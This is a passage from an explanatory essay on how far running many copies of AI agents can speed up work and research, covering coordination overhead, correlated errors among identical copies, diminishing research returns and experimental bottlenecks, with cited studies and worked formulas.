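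Amdahl's law applies to the time needed for one fixed job. A million copies could also do a million separate jobs, and copies that ran faster would finish the sequential thinking sooner. Many copies could also attempt the same hard problem. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is $1 - 0.999^N$. That is 63% for 1,000 attempts and more than 99.99% for 10,000, the number of agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Someone or something still has to recognise the successful attempt, which a proof checker does well in mathematics. But if no copy could ever have the necessary idea, more attempts don't help.

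### What coordination costs

Workers who depend on each other also have to spend time communicating. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Suppose each worker spends 1% of its time keeping up with each colleague. The useful work that $N$ workers do is then

$$N\,(1 - 0.01(N-1))$$

Ten workers do as much as 9.1 people working without interruption, and fifty do as much as 25.5. Beyond about fifty, each new worker takes up more of the others' time than it contributes, and a team of 101 would spend all its time communicating.

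Human organisations reduce this overhead with managers and departments. Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* warned that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes a structured team that limits which agents communicate with each other. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI organisations might need fewer layers of management than human ones because an AI chief executive could, in some sense, talk to every employee. Faster communication would reduce the 1% in the formula above and allow much larger teams, but a team in which everyone had to keep up with everyone else would still have a maximum useful size.

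Experiments have found that current models can have substantial difficulty coordinating in larger groups. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled the number of agents in a simulated organisation from 10 to 20. Most models completed more tasks in total, but nearly all became less efficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%, apparently because agents struggled to deal with all the requests in time.

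How much a team helps also depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each team the same total computation as the single agent.

| Task | Change compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a coordinator | 80.8% better |
| Web browsing, with agents that talk to each other | 9.2% better |
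| Planning in a game, all kinds of team | 39% to 70% worse |

Financial analysis divides easily into separate questions, whereas each step of a plan depends on earlier steps. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could already solve more than about 45% of the problems. Agents that worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams whose coordinator checked the work. Because the total computation was fixed, each team member had less of it than the single agent did. The results are therefore better evidence about how to divide a fixed amount of computation than about what a developer could achieve by adding agents and paying for the extra computation.

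The philosopher Toby Ord has looked at that second question. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that a team of four agents used about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance, but could theoretically finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents had about the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If $N$ agents are equivalent to one agent with $N^\lambda$ times the tokens, $\lambda$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. A million agents would then be equivalent to one agent with between 1,000 and 16,000 times the tokens, if the pattern held that far. Ord had hoped for a lower value, because it would have made runaway AI self-improvement less likely.

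In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Naam (2026) is more sceptical. Naam agrees that teams of agents save time but argues that they do much less to help AI solve harder problems. The gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, though Naam admits that there is less experimental data than one would like.

Ord and Naam could both be right. Ord estimated how much extra thinking a team can replace, but the extra thinking may not help much. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models stop improving fairly soon when given more computation for a problem, so a thousand times as much might let them solve only slightly harder problems. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a very large team can solve an extremely hard problem. But we don't know how far a few agents would have got with more time, so it is difficult to say how much the other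 thousands contributed.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

If the ring strategy beats one copy of KataGo, it will probably beat a thousand copies too. Having the copies vote won't help, because voting only removes mistakes that they don't share.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from statistics to estimate how many independent agents a team is really worth:

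$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. With $\rho = 0.25$, a team of 30 is equivalent to about 3.6 independent agents, and a team of any size is equivalent to at most four. If $\rho$ fell as the team grew, the limit could be higher or disappear.

One study tested teams of up to 30 copies of small language models. Each copy answered a question alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing the others' answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies produced hardly more variety than one, and they agreed almost completely even before seeing each other's answers. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 copies had about as much variety as six independent agents when each only reviewed its own work, but less than two independent agents when the copies debated.

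Agents that are all correct will agree, so agreement isn't always bad. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also checked how often copies were right or wrong on the same questions, and found a firm limit there too. Debate itself seemed to contribute little. On the arithmetic problems, copies that saw irrelevant answers to other questions did about as well as copies that reviewed their own answers, which suggests that the benefit came mostly from looking at the problem again.

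Of the changes tested, only mixing models from different developers raised the limit. Most of the models tested were far smaller than the best current ones, so the numbers may not apply to those. The problem probably still does to some extent, because copies of even a very capable model share the same training, including its gaps.

People in an organisation also differ because they specialise. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation among AI agents is often superficial today, with one general model playing several roles under different instructions. They leave open how much a group of identical models can gain from this. Developers could instead train copies of a model differently, as a company might send one employee to law school and another to a laboratory. They are also starting to train models to work in teams. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) describes an example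 in which training agents to communicate costs about $50 in computing. Results from models without such training may therefore underestimate what later teams can do.

### When research gets harder

A large workforce of AI researchers could try to overcome all these limits by improving AI itself. A common objection is that research gets harder as a field uses up its easier ideas. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore had to grow by around 7% a year for about forty years to keep the same rate of progress.

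In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites diminishing returns of this kind as a reason not to expect AI to improve itself explosively. If each improvement takes more work than the last, smarter or more numerous AI researchers may only keep progress steady.

Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers are much easier to add than human ones. Training a scientist takes years, but a company could multiply its AI researchers by 18 within hours if it moved computing power from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new hardware. If the number it could afford grew tenfold a year, it would be 18 times as large after about 15 months. They say the cost would be the same, but the tenfold figure includes growth in spending. Without that growth, the increase would take about two years, still far less than four decades.

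If these growth rates continued, the number of AI researchers could rise a thousandfold in three years. Human research effort, growing at 7% a year, would take about a century to rise that much. Diminishing returns at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured would therefore slow AI research only slightly for some time, if extra copies contributed about as much as extra people. Copies that make the same mistakes could contribute much less.

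The reply also covers only the thinking, and research needs experiments too. If experiments take a fifth of a project's time and researchers can't shorten them, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of five, even if all the thinking becomes instant. In AI research, experiments also need many of the same chips as the AI systems doing the research, so running more copies of those systems can leave less computing power for testing their ideas. Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Some of those tokens may have gone into choosing better experiments, but the figures suggest that it is much easier to increase thinking than testing.

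AI can do some of the laboratory work too. Clark describes SciUniverse, a test with 92 tasks in mostly automated laboratories, such as preparing samples and interpreting measurements. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with a pass rate of 45.3%. Better systems could run more experiments at once and waste fewer, though they would still need equipment and materials. Clark also quotes Google DeepMind researchers who expect physical resources and testing to limit AI scientists more than a shortage of promising ideas.

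The effect will vary by field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect the largest gains in areas such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. A million AI researchers could design a better drug and test many versions of it in parallel, but measuring its effects on patients five years after treatment would still take five years.
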